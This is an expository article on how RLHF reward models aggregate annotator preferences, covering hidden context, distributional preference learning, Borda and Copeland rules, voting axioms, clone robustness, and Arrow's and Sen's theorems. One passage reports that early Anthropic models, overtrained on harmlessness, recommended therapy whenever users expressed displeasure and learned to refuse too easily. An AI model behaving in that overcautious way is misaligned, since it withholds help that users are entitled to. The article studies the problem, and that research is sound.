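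In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), annotators chatted with a language model and chose between two responses at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, so the other response was treated as the better one. The first batch had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Later batches added 74,000 helpfulness comparisons and only 2,000 harmlessness comparisons.

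The researchers mostly let annotators decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. When the researchers later judged a sample of the same pairs of responses, they agreed with the annotators about 63 per cent of the time, which they called poor. The interface recorded how strongly annotators preferred a response, but the researchers used this only to drop the weakest preferences.

Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. If someone asks for help planning a bank robbery, the most helpful response is also the most harmful. Reward models trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other kind. Models trained on both did well on each, and large models were less sensitive to the balance between the two kinds. Giving the harmlessness data ten times as much weight in the loss lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4 per cent in a model with 13 million parameters,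 but by only 1.5 per cent in one with 52 billion.

The balance also affected the language models Anthropic trained against these scores. Some early ones recommended therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. Refusing is easy to learn, and the data contained little about good answers to harmful requests because annotators had picked out the worst responses. Using more helpfulness prompts in training partly solved the problem. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic reported that models trained on both kinds of data were significantly more harmless than models trained on helpfulness data alone.

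### Hidden context

Hidden context is anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model. The term comes from *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023). In Anthropic's pooled data, the hidden context is the question the annotator was answering. A response y has utility u(y, z), where z is the hidden context, but the reward model has to give y the same score r(y) for every z. The win rate P(y ≻ y′) is the share of cases in which u(y, z) is higher than u(y′, z), with ties counting as half.

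The annotator's identity is also hidden context, and so is the day of the week if it affects her choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues also count momentary errors of judgment as hidden context by treating each error as part of z. Hidden context therefore covers both noise and real disagreement, and their results apply to any mixture of the two.

The original dataset does not hide the context well, because a reward model reads the prompt, and a prompt about robbing a bank suggests which question the annotator was answering. Bai and colleagues suspected that their reward models first identified the kind of data and then scored the response accordingly. Siththaranjan and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they trained on the original labels. To hide the context properly, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite question. When GPT-3.5 answered the same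 question as the human annotators, it agreed with them 63 per cent of the time. The experiments described below used this partly relabelled dataset.

### Why the fitted scores follow Borda's order

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by Borda score, which is a response's average win rate against the other responses. The proof covers an idealised case with one prompt, n responses and unlimited data, where every pair is compared equally often and training can set each response's score freely. Halpern and colleagues give a short version of the proof, which goes as follows.

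1. Take two responses y and z with a score gap d = r(y) − r(z). Their average loss is −P(y ≻ z) log σ(d) − P(z ≻ y) log σ(−d). If we raise r(y) slightly, this loss changes at the rate σ(d) − P(y ≻ z), which is the predicted win rate minus the actual one.

2. Response y forms a pair with each of the other n − 1 responses. At the minimum of the total loss, a small change in r(y) makes no difference, so the rates from all these pairs add up to zero:

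   Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y ≻ z), summing over every z other than y.

   The right-hand side is n − 1 times the Borda score of y.

3. Add σ(r(y) − r(y)) = ½ to both sides. The left-hand side is now f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all n responses. This function is the same whichever response we started with, and it always rises as t rises. The response with the higher score therefore has the higher Borda score, and vice versa.

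The second step also shows that each response's predicted average win rate exactly matches its actual average, even if the predictions for individual pairs are far off.

Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty for large scores, which keeps the scores finite when one response wins every comparison, without changing the order. The second step relies on the logistic curve, while the third needs only a curve that never goes flat. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) estimates the curve from the data and allows flat stretches, where two responses can have different scores but the same predicted win rates. In that case, it recommends ranking directly by Borda count. Unequal comparison frequencies can also change the order, as they did in the Condorcet cycle that Pukdee and colleagues' result helped to explain. Real reward models also depart from the ideal because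 they compute all their scores with the same network and cannot set each one freely.

Much of this mathematics is older than language models. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in the second step to Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957, and Henry Daniels and Thomas Jech later restated it. All of them assumed that the win rates really came from a Bradley–Terry model. In 2009, Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues published the result in nearly the form above. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to RLHF and to hidden context.

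### Three annotators against two

Suppose three annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and two rank them B, C, A. Three of the five rank A first, so a majority prefers A to B and to C, which makes A the Condorcet winner. All five prefer B to C.

Borda's rule picks B because it has the highest average win rate. B wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with A and 100 per cent with C, for an average of 70 per cent. A wins 60 per cent against each rival, and C averages 20 per cent. A Bradley–Terry fit also ranks B first, with scores of about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C.

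| Comparison | Actual win rate | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The fitted averages are still correct. For example, B's 58 and 82 per cent average 70 per cent, just as 40 and 100 per cent do. But the model wrongly predicts that most annotators prefer B to A. Training a language model against these scores makes the reversal worse. If the base model produces A and B equally often, the trained model at τ = 0.1 produces B about 21 times as often as A.

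C affects the result even though nobody ranks it first. If the developer never samples C, the fit puts A ahead of B by 0.41. Including C helps B relative to A, because B always beats C and A beats it only three times in five. This violates the independence condition in Arrow's theorem, and whether the violation occurs here depends on which responses a language model happened to generate.

### When the scores follow average utility

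Siththaranjan and colleagues found a condition under which the fitted scores rank responses by average utility across the population. A person's deviation is their utility for a response minus the population's average for that response. The rankings match if these deviations are independent from one response to the next and have the same distribution for every response. The proof also excludes some unusual distributions. Roughly, hidden context changes the ranking little if it affects every response by similar, unrelated amounts.

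Combining disagreement this way does more damage when people disagree about one response but not the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college.

Suppose that when a response mentions the grants, 80 per cent of students lose 1 unit of utility each and the other 20 per cent, who have low incomes, gain 10 units each. On average, students gain 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. But the response that leaves the grants out wins 80 per cent of comparisons, so the fitted reward model scores it 1.39 higher. At τ = 0.1, a model that started out producing both responses equally often would end up leaving the grants out about a million times as often as it mentioned them. The comparisons would be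 the same if each low-income student gained 1,000 units instead of 10. If students wrote their family income in the prompt, however, the context would no longer be hidden, and the reward model could learn to score the same advice differently for different students.

Nor is it enough for majorities to side with average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a counterexample with three responses.

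| Response | Utility | Average utility | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for the rest | 6.0 | 0.60 |
| B | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 0.65 |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 0.25 |

A majority prefers A to B, A to C and B to C, and average utility gives the same order. The fitted reward model still ranks B first, because a Borda score depends only on how many responses each person ranks below a given response. For the 60 per cent who like A, a utility of 10 instead of 3 moves A up only one place.

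Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. Their proof uses two populations choosing between responses A and B, where everyone gets a utility of 0 from A. In the first population, half the people get 3 from B and half get −1, for an average of 1. In the second, half get 1 from B and half get −3, for an average of −1. Both populations split evenly between A and B, so any method that always turns the same data into the same scores must rank A and B the same way for both, and will be wrong about at least one population.

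The theorem covers comparisons, so a developer could instead ask annotators to report their utilities as numbers. Ordinary least-squares regression would then recover the average utility for each response, but the average is only useful if one person's 70 means the same as another's.

A developer can also keep track of who made each choice. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that estimate each person's utilities separately and then combine them by an explicit rule, such as a weighted average. It assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the response. The developer can then maximise average utility while limiting the harm to any individual or group. Comparing utilities between people remains difficult, though, because averaging Bradley–Terry estimates gives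 more influence to people who choose consistently, whether or not they care more.

### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning (DPL), which works with pooled comparisons and needs no record of the context. DPL gives each response a probability distribution over scores instead of a single score. The distribution is meant to represent how much the response's utility varies with the hidden context.

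In the mean-and-variance version, the reward model outputs a mean μ(y) and a standard deviation s(y) for each response, which define a normal distribution. The loss for a comparison in which y⁺ beat y⁻ is

−log Φ([μ(y⁺) − μ(y⁻)] / √(s(y⁺)² + s(y⁻)²)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below t. The whole expression after the minus sign is the log of the chance that a random draw for y⁺ beats one for y⁻. Thurstone's law takes the same form when the impressions of different specimens fluctuate by different amounts.

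The categorical version outputs probabilities for ten evenly spaced scores between 0 and 1. Its loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability that a score drawn for the chosen response exceeds one drawn for the rejected response, with ties counting as half. It can represent a distribution with two peaks, which might suit a response that is very good by one standard and very bad by another. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) takes a related approach and shows that it includes the Bradley–Terry model as a special case.

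More data does not shrink these distributions to a point, because their spread represents variation among judgments, not the developer's uncertainty. In a test on artificial data, each option was a number x between 0 and 1. Its utility was x if x was below 0.8, and otherwise 2x or 0 with equal probability. Ordinary scores closely followed Borda's order. DPL correctly gave wide distributions to the options above 0.8.

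To summarise a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues use a measure called r², the share of variation in scores that the responses themselves account for:

r² = variance of μ(y) / [variance of μ(y) + average of s(y)²].

An r² of 1 means that hidden context has no effect, and lower values mean a larger effect. They fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on Anthropic's data with the added labels from GPT-3.5.

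| Labels used for training | r², mean-and-variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the added context without information about which label answered which question. But an r² value has no fixed meaning on its own. The categorical model gives 0.53 for harmlessness labels alone, and the mean-and-variance model gives the same value for the mixture. A developer with a single pooled dataset would have nothing to compare its value with. Hidden context also includes noise, so a low r² could result from disagreement among annotators or from carelessness.

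The loss also treats the draws for the two responses as independent, which is questionable because a real annotator brings the same context to each. Someone judging helpfulness, for example, applies that standard to both responses.

### Ranking by the worst plausible score

Siththaranjan and colleagues used the spread to make reward models more cautious. A risk-averse model ranks responses by a low quantile, here the score that only 1 per cent of the distribution falls below, instead of by the mean. Suppose a harmful answer has a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, while a safe answer has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but the risk-averse model ranks the safe one first because its low quantile is −0.7, compared with −3.7 for the harmful one.

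They tested this on 187 pairs of existing chatbot answers, each with one safe and one harmful answer to the same prompt. They also measured how often each reward model picked the response that annotators had judged more helpful.

| Reward model | Labels used for training | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
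| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Training on harmlessness alone nearly eliminated the errors, but the model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. Among the models trained on both kinds of label, the risk-averse categorical model did best, with errors on 25 pairs compared with 47 for the standard model. The improvement came from the risk aversion, because both versions of DPL did worse than the standard model when ranking by the mean. The risk-averse mean-and-variance model made only nine fewer errors than the standard model, a small difference for a sample of this size.

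These figures describe how reward models score existing answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a language model against the new scores, so their experiment does not show whether the advantage would persist under optimisation. A developer who has recorded which question each annotator answered can more simply train two reward models and combine them explicitly. DPL is more useful if nobody recorded the context, for instance because annotators interpreted the same instructions differently.

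Risk aversion suits cases where avoiding the worst outcome matters most. It would not help the low-income students in the Pell Grant example. Mentioning the grants leaves most students 1 unit worse off than omitting them, so the cautious choice is to omit them. Siththaranjan and colleagues also suggest using the spread to find responses that people should examine before a model's release. That would work better here, provided the model learned that students differ on whether the grants should be mentioned.

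### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

Developers often record only the majority's choice for each pair. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the voting rule. A 60 to 40 split enters the training data as 100 to 0, so a response's average win rate becomes the share of majority contests it wins. The fitted reward model still ranks responses by average win rate, but that ranking is now the one Copeland's rule would give.

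In the five-annotator example, A wins both of its majority contests, B wins one and C wins none. The fitted order is therefore A, B, C, with the Condorcet winner first. But majority labels leave out the margins, so the reward model counts the narrow preference for A over B as much as the unanimous one for B over C. Majority labels don't help in the Pell Grant case either, because they make an 80 per cent majority against mentioning the grants look unanimous.

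In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF works so well in practice if it can fail to respect majorities. They argue that the failures disappear under mild assumptions. This result applies if a single person judges each comparison, according to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), because each comparison then has one all-or-nothing label, as it would if the label were set by majority vote.

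But one annotator's judgment may not match the majority in the population. If we pick an annotator at random for each pair in the five-annotator example, independently of the other pairs, A wins both of its recorded comparisons only 36 per cent of the time. A reward model trained on many prompts may also pool single judgments on similar responses, which would bring it closer to the population's win rates and so to Borda's rule.

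A developer can also choose the rule after collecting the data, by training a model to predict the win rate for each pair of responses instead of a score for each response. Borda's and Copeland's rules need only these win rates. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, among rules that award points for each place in a ranking, only Borda's (or a rescaled version of it) can work from win rates alone.

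Choosing the response with the most first places requires more information than how annotators split on each pair. If one annotator ranks three responses B, A, C and another ranks them C, A, B, every pair splits evenly. The same is true if the rankings are A, B, C and C, B, A, but A gets no first places in the first case and one in the second.

### Broad acceptability or majority support

Borda's rule is reasonable in the five-annotator example because every annotator ranks B first or second, while two of the five rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the rule as favouring responses that are acceptable to many people over ones with a narrow majority behind them, which is attractive for an assistant that has to give everyone the same answer. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the rule also respects unanimous preferences. Ignoring extreme utilities can be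 another advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

However, A loses under this rule even though three of the five annotators think it is the best response available. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same pattern of rankings, with colours in place of responses, and calls the outcome counterintuitive. Broadly acceptable answers can also be bland. An answer that takes a clear position may lose to one that nobody minds, even if many people would have found the first more useful. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests this may be one reason, along with deliberate safety training, that some models feel like "the safe average". Testing this would require training otherwise identical models under different voting rules.

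The rule's scores are also easy to distort. Adding near-duplicates of C would widen B's lead, because B beats each of them. If the three annotators who favour A claimed to prefer C to B, A would have the highest Borda score.

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) discusses differences between comparison data and votes that affect how far results from voting theory apply. In most elections, each voter casts one ballot, but at one stage of Anthropic's project, roughly 20 annotators had produced about 80 per cent of the data. Someone who judges a thousand pairs has as much influence on a pooled win rate as a hundred people who judge ten pairs each, and switching from Borda's rule to Copeland's would not change that.

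## Six responses and a reversed unanimous preference: testing reward models against voting axioms

Borda's rule never ranks a response below one that every annotator likes less. A Bradley–Terry fit has the same guarantee if training can set each response's score freely, because it then ranks responses in the same order as Borda's rule. Real reward models, however, compute all their scores from one shared set of weights, which lets them score responses that no annotator has seen. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) showed in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that the guarantee can fail when scores are linked in this way.

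They tested reward models against two axioms:

- Pareto optimality: if every annotator prefers y to y′, then y gets the higher score.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of responses, and the reward model is capable of producing that ranking, then it does so.

Pareto optimality is Arrow's weak Pareto condition applied to scores, and every standard voting rule meets it. Majority consistency takes the idea that a Condorcet winner should come first and extends it to the whole ranking. Copeland's rule is majority consistent. Borda's rule is not, because in the earlier example with five annotators it puts B first even though majorities rank the responses A, B, C.

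Ge and colleagues studied linear reward models, which describe each response with a list of numbers, called a feature vector, and score it by a weighted sum of those numbers. Many reward models end in a step like this, with features taken from a language model's internal representation of the text. The researchers held the features fixed and fitted only the weights. They also assumed that each annotator ranks responses by a weighted sum of the same features, with her own weights, so a linear model could reproduce any one annotator's ranking perfectly.

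### Where the reversal comes from

The counterexample has three responses, A, B and C, and a near neighbour of each. The paper does not specify the group sizes or the small distances. In the version below, two annotators share one ranking and a third has a different one. The last column gives the scores from a Bradley–Terry fit.

| Response | Features | Place for the first two annotators | Place for the third | Fitted score |
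|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 1 | 6 | 0.93 |
| A′ | (1.9, 1) | 2 | 5 | 0.89 |
| B | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 0.51 |
| B′ | (0.9, 1) | 4 | 3 | 0.47 |
| C′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 5 | 1 | −0.04 |
| C | (0, 0) | 6 | 2 | 0 |

The first two annotators rank by the weights (1, 4) and the third by (−1, 0). (The paper gives (1, 1) for the first group, which would put C′ just below C. This looks like a slip, and it doesn't affect the result.)

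All three annotators prefer C′ to C, the only pair on which they all agree. The fitted weights, about 0.42 and 0.09, rank C′ below C. The fit also fails majority consistency, because the first two annotators form a majority on every pair and the weights (1, 4) would have reproduced their ranking.

C′ has 0.1 less of the first feature than C and 0.05 more of the second. If the first weight is positive, C′ can outscore C only if the second weight is more than twice the first. A's lead over B is the first weight alone, and B's lead over C is the sum of the two weights. Putting C′ above C would therefore make B's lead over C more than three times A's lead over B. But the same two-to-one majority supports both leads, and the loss is lowest when they are about equal. Twelve of the fifteen pairs compare an A with a B, an A with a C or a B with a C. Getting the one unanimous pair right would worsen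 the fit to those twelve.

The problem can also arise with losses other than Bradley–Terry. Ge and colleagues proved this for any convex loss that falls below its value at a score gap of zero, as long as the loss is strictly convex or never decreases as the error grows. The standard losses meet these conditions, though the group sizes and distances that produce the problem may differ between losses.

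An unrestricted fit avoids the reversal because anyone who prefers C′ to C also prefers C′ to everything she ranks below C. C′ therefore does at least as well as C against each of the other responses, and it also beats C directly. On average, C′ beats 2.33 of the other five responses and C beats 1.33. An unrestricted fit orders responses by these averages, so C′ scores higher. A linear model can't raise the score of C′ without changing other scores, because they all depend on the same weights.

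The consequences are small in this example. If a language model starts out producing all six responses equally often, training with τ = 0.1 makes it produce C about 1.5 times as often as C′, but A about 11,000 times as often as C. The proof works only when C and C′ are close together, so the reversed gap is always slight. It shows that a reward model is not guaranteed to preserve a unanimous preference, but not how often or how badly a deployed one would fail to. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical.

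### A rule that satisfies both axioms

One possible fix is to record only the majority's choice for each pair, as many developers already do. This restores majority consistency, because if some weights reproduce the majority's choice on every pair, multiplying them by a large enough number brings the loss arbitrarily close to its minimum.

It doesn't restore Pareto optimality, though. Ge and colleagues proved that no linear rule can guarantee it if the rule uses only the winner of each majority contest. In their proof, five annotators rank nine responses, and all five put the same response, M, second. Given M's features, no weights can rank it first, so the rule has to place another response above it. Whichever response the rule puts first, there is a set of five rankings with the same majority results in which every annotator prefers M to that response. The majority results alone can't be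 used to distinguish those rankings from the annotators' actual ones.

Their own rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, uses both kinds of information:

1. Count how many majority contests each response wins, which is its Copeland score.
2. Discard every ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference or that no set of weights can produce.
3. Among the remaining rankings, give first place to the response with the highest Copeland score that can come first. Then fill second place in the same way, and so on down.

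For the six responses above, the rule returns A, A′, B, B′, C′, C. It always satisfies the two axioms. It also ranks a response first if more than half of annotators do, and keeps a winning response first if an annotator moves it up her ranking. The computation is manageable because the number of small optimisation problems to solve grows with the square of the number of responses.

One drawback of the rule is that it requires data on which preferences are unanimous and which response the majority prefers in each pair, and a dataset with one judgment per pair contains neither. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating them by sampling, or by fitting weights to each annotator and filling in the rest of that annotator's ranking. The rule also treats a majority of 51 per cent like one of 99 per cent, and it chooses a ranking rather than scores. Weights of (1, 4) and (10, 40) produce the same ranking,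 but the gaps between scores are ten times wider with the second set. Those gaps determine how far training with a KL penalty moves the language model, so a developer would have to set them by some other method.

Pooling data can also change the winner. In one of the paper's examples, five annotators and a separate group of three yield the same ranking of seven responses, but a different response wins when the groups are combined. A rule that avoids this is called separable. The linear version of Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements with annotators, is separable and satisfies majority consistency, but it can reverse unanimous preferences. Forbidding such reversals makes it no longer separable.

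### Larger models and better-chosen comparisons

Developers train reward models by minimising a loss, but the leximax rule would require a different method. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, looked for a fix that keeps the usual training.

They first found a simpler way to produce the reversal, using only one annotator. Suppose she gives two features the weights 0.5 and 1, and three responses have the feature values (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1). She scores them 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so she prefers the third to the second. Suppose also that the reward model's weights are limited in size, so that their squares must add up to 1. The best fit then puts nearly all the weight on the first feature, because that separates the first response from the other two. As a result, the third response scores about −0.09 and falls below the second.

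Disagreement also keeps the weights small, even without an explicit limit. When annotators are divided over a pair, training penalizes a large reward gap in either direction, because it makes some of the recorded choices very improbable. Frequent comparisons, and comparisons between responses with very different features, then have the most influence on how the model uses those features.

More flexible models don't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that unanimous preferences can still be reversed when the score is a polynomial of any fixed maximum degree in the features. If the polynomial can include squares and products of two features, eight responses are enough. They proved the same for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable limits on the weights. In each proof, they choose the model first and then construct more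 responses than it can fit correctly, so a larger model needs a counterexample with more responses. They conjecture that the result extends to transformers, the kind of network behind language models. A proof of this would still not show that ordinary training data contains such counterexamples.

Changing the data works better, at least in theory. The difference between two responses' features gives each comparison a direction and a length. If comparisons cover all directions equally, all have the same length, and at least two annotators have different weights, a linear fit satisfies Pareto optimality, even for pairs that nobody compared. A developer can equalise the lengths by rescaling each difference. Balancing the directions is harder and may require new data, especially because real feature vectors often have hundreds or thousands of entries.

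Majority consistency fails even with this ideal data, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is desirable here. If 51 per cent of annotators share one set of weights and 49 per cent share another, the axiom requires the reward model to follow the first group entirely, and a shift of two percentage points would make it follow the second group instead. A developer might reasonably want a compromise between the two groups.

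They also think Pareto optimality matters most when the "annotators" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Unanimity is rare in a large group of people but common among three principles. A reward model that violates Pareto optimality can give a higher score to a response that is less helpful, less honest and more harmful than another.

Another possible remedy is to give the model richer features instead of a richer formula, so that it can tell more responses apart. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) argue that richer features help with one problem but expose another. They split a reward model's avoidable loss into an embedding loss, which comes from treating different responses as the same, and an agreement cost, which comes from preferences that no single score can fit.

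The example is a Condorcet cycle of three responses with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), where each response beats the next by two to one. If the reward model uses only the first feature, it must give the first and third responses the same score. If it uses both features, it can score all three differently, but no set of scores can match the cycle. The total loss is 0.057 per comparison in both cases, but adding the second feature turns all of the embedding loss into agreement cost.

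Dong and colleagues found the same tradeoff in simulations and in real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. As they added features, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. The rise in the total beyond that point presumably comes from how they fitted the models or built the features. A perfectly fitted reward model could ignore an extra feature, so adding one could never increase its total loss on the same data. It is safer to conclude that once a model can distinguish all the responses, further detail won't remove the loss due to cycles.

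### Near-duplicate responses

Adding clones, which are near-duplicates of other responses, to the comparison can also affect the result. In the earlier example, three of the five annotators rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, so B has the highest average win rate. Suppose we add three copies of B that everyone finds exactly as good as the original. A beats C and each of the four Bs 60 per cent of the time, so it wins an average of 3.0 comparisons out of five. B wins 0.4 against A, 1 against C and 0.5 against each copy, for a total of 2.9, which puts A ahead even though the annotators' preferences haven't changed.

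Language models often produce clones, which are rare in elections. Halpern and colleagues point out that a model's responses to one prompt tend to cluster around a few answers, each of which can appear in many paraphrases. The number of versions of each answer in the data depends on how the developer samples and filters responses, and may have little to do with what annotators want.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, turned this concern into an axiom. A method is robust to approximate clones if, for any tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding a response within ε of an existing one has two effects:

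- the new response and its neighbour get scores within δ of each other
- no existing response's score changes by more than δ.

The axiom assumes that the win rates in the data match those in the population, so a method doesn't fail it for learning from new evidence. They proved that the standard Bradley–Terry fit, with a small penalty for large scores, fails the axiom.

Their remedy is to give crowded responses less weight. Imagine every possible response as a point in space. The weight w(y) is the share of that space that lies closer to y than to any other response in the data. The loss becomes

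−Σ w(y) w(y′) P(y ≻ y′) log σ(r(y) − r(y′)) + (λ/2) Σ w(y) r(y)²,

where the first sum covers every ordered pair of responses and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Procaccia and colleagues proved that this version is robust, provided that annotators' utilities change smoothly as one moves through the space. It ranks responses by a weighted average win rate.

In the five-annotator example, suppose A, B and C each start with a weight of one third. If we add three exact copies of B, the four identical responses share B's third. If we count a response's comparison with itself as half a win, the weighted average win rate is 0.63 for B and 0.57 for A, both before and after the copying.

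Adding a near-copy of a response slightly changes the combined weight of the response and its copy. Procaccia and colleagues place three responses at corners of a square, where the one at (1, 1) has a weight of 0.375. Adding a clone at (0.9, 1) reduces the original's weight to 0.025 and gives the clone 0.395, for a combined weight of 0.42.

The researchers also tried both methods on descriptions of Paris. They used GPT-4o mini to write the descriptions and to simulate three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, descriptions featuring romance scored highest on average in the original data, but those featuring art overtook them when the researchers added clones. With the weighted fit, adding clones barely changed the averages. The researchers built this case to show the problem, so it doesn't indicate how often clones distort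 real reward models.

The method's results depend on how a developer measures similarity. In the Paris test, another OpenAI model converted the texts into numerical representations, and similarity was the distance between them. Two medical answers that differ only in the dose could be very close by that measure, although one is safe and the other is dangerous. This would break the assumption that utilities change smoothly. The boundaries of the space also matter, and a bizarre response could get a large weight simply because no other response is near it. Halpern and colleagues observe that the method replaces finding duplicates with deciding when two responses count as close.

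### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Each repair loses some desirable property, so there may be no method that can have them all. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied Arrow's theorem to RLHF and concluded that no unique voting rule exists for aligning AI systems democratically.

Arrow's theorem applies to a single prompt with a fixed list of responses. Scores put the responses in order, so a reward model produces the kind of group ranking that Arrow studied. The theorem still applies when annotators compare only some pairs of responses, because a method that handles partial comparisons must also work when the comparisons are complete. A developer who wants only the best response, not a full ranking, faces a similar limit. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, note that a similar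 theorem covers rules that pick a single winner.

As the example with five annotators showed, an unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow's theorem implies that any algorithm that satisfies this condition must violate at least one of the other four.

Arrow's theorem does not imply that RLHF is a dictatorship, or that all ways of combining preferences are equally bad. Some rules that violate independence reverse unanimous preferences, and others never do. The theorem also requires a rule to handle every possible combination of rankings, whereas annotators often agree. It covers only rankings, so it does not apply to a developer who can measure and compare how strongly people feel.

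Somebody has to choose which condition to drop, and the choice of loss function can settle this without anyone noticing. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) make the choice explicit by designing losses whose best fits correspond to different voting rules and working out which axioms each one satisfies.

Mishra also applied Amartya Sen's theorem that no rule can handle every combination of preferences, respect unanimous preferences and give at least two people the final say over some choice of their own. Suppose an assistant could tell a crude joke to Ana, to Ben or to nobody. Ana would rather nobody heard it, but would sooner hear it herself than have Ben enjoy it. Ben wants it told, preferably to Ana, who he thinks needs it. If Ana decides whether she hears the joke, telling nobody ranks above telling Ana. If Ben decides whether he hears it, telling Ben ranks above telling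 nobody. But both of them prefer telling Ana to telling Ben, which completes a cycle.

The conflict arises because Ana and Ben each care about what the other hears. Annotators rarely get to express such preferences, since they normally judge a response without considering who else will receive it. Sen's theorem is therefore more relevant to personalised assistants, where one user may object to what another has chosen, than to a reward model that gives everyone the same scores.

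### How far annotations resemble votes

In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) set out where the comparison with elections breaks down.

| | Voting | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Options | A short, fixed list | A sample from an endless supply of prompts and responses |
| People | A fixed set of voters, who often rank every option | Annotators who may not represent users, each comparing a few responses |
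| Result | One winner or several | A function that scores any response, including new ones |
| Test of success | Axioms, or the utility of the outcome | How well the scores and the trained model do on new prompts |

Some axioms therefore need rewriting. Dai and Fleisig restate unanimity to cover responses and people that the developer never sampled. If everyone in the population prefers one response to another by more than some margin, the reward model must score it higher by more than that margin. This requirement is stronger than Pareto optimality on a fixed list and closer to what a developer needs.

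Their version of Condorcet consistency differs from the standard one more than they suggest. It requires the reward model to favour the response with the higher average utility across the population, which may not be the one most people prefer. They describe this as capturing majority preference, but in the earlier example of 60 people with a slight preference and 40 with a strong one, their axiom favours the response the 40 prefer.

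Other axioms serve no purpose for reward models, such as the requirement that an election should not end in a tie. Dai and Fleisig also consider strategic voting less of a worry for reward models, partly because research on a related problem suggests that around 10 per cent of annotators would have to coordinate to have much effect. That is less reassuring for a small pool, such as the 20 or so annotators who produced most of Anthropic's early data, where 10 per cent is two people.

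In a short summary of *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Micha (2025) recommends axioms for cases where people really disagree, rather than cases where their answers are noisy estimates of a shared truth. A reward model that has learned from thousands of other proofs may be right to overrule three people who check a proof and all miss the same error. But it is hard to see what would justify overruling three people who all prefer the gentler of two replies to a personal question. If a dataset mixes both kinds of question, a developer can't choose one loss function to settle when the model should overrule people.

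Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation for why RLHF works well despite failing these axioms. They proved that when at most one annotator judges each pair and the reward model can fit the resulting labels freely, the fitted scores satisfy majority consistency and put the Condorcet winner first, if there is one. The result allows for cycles in the labels.

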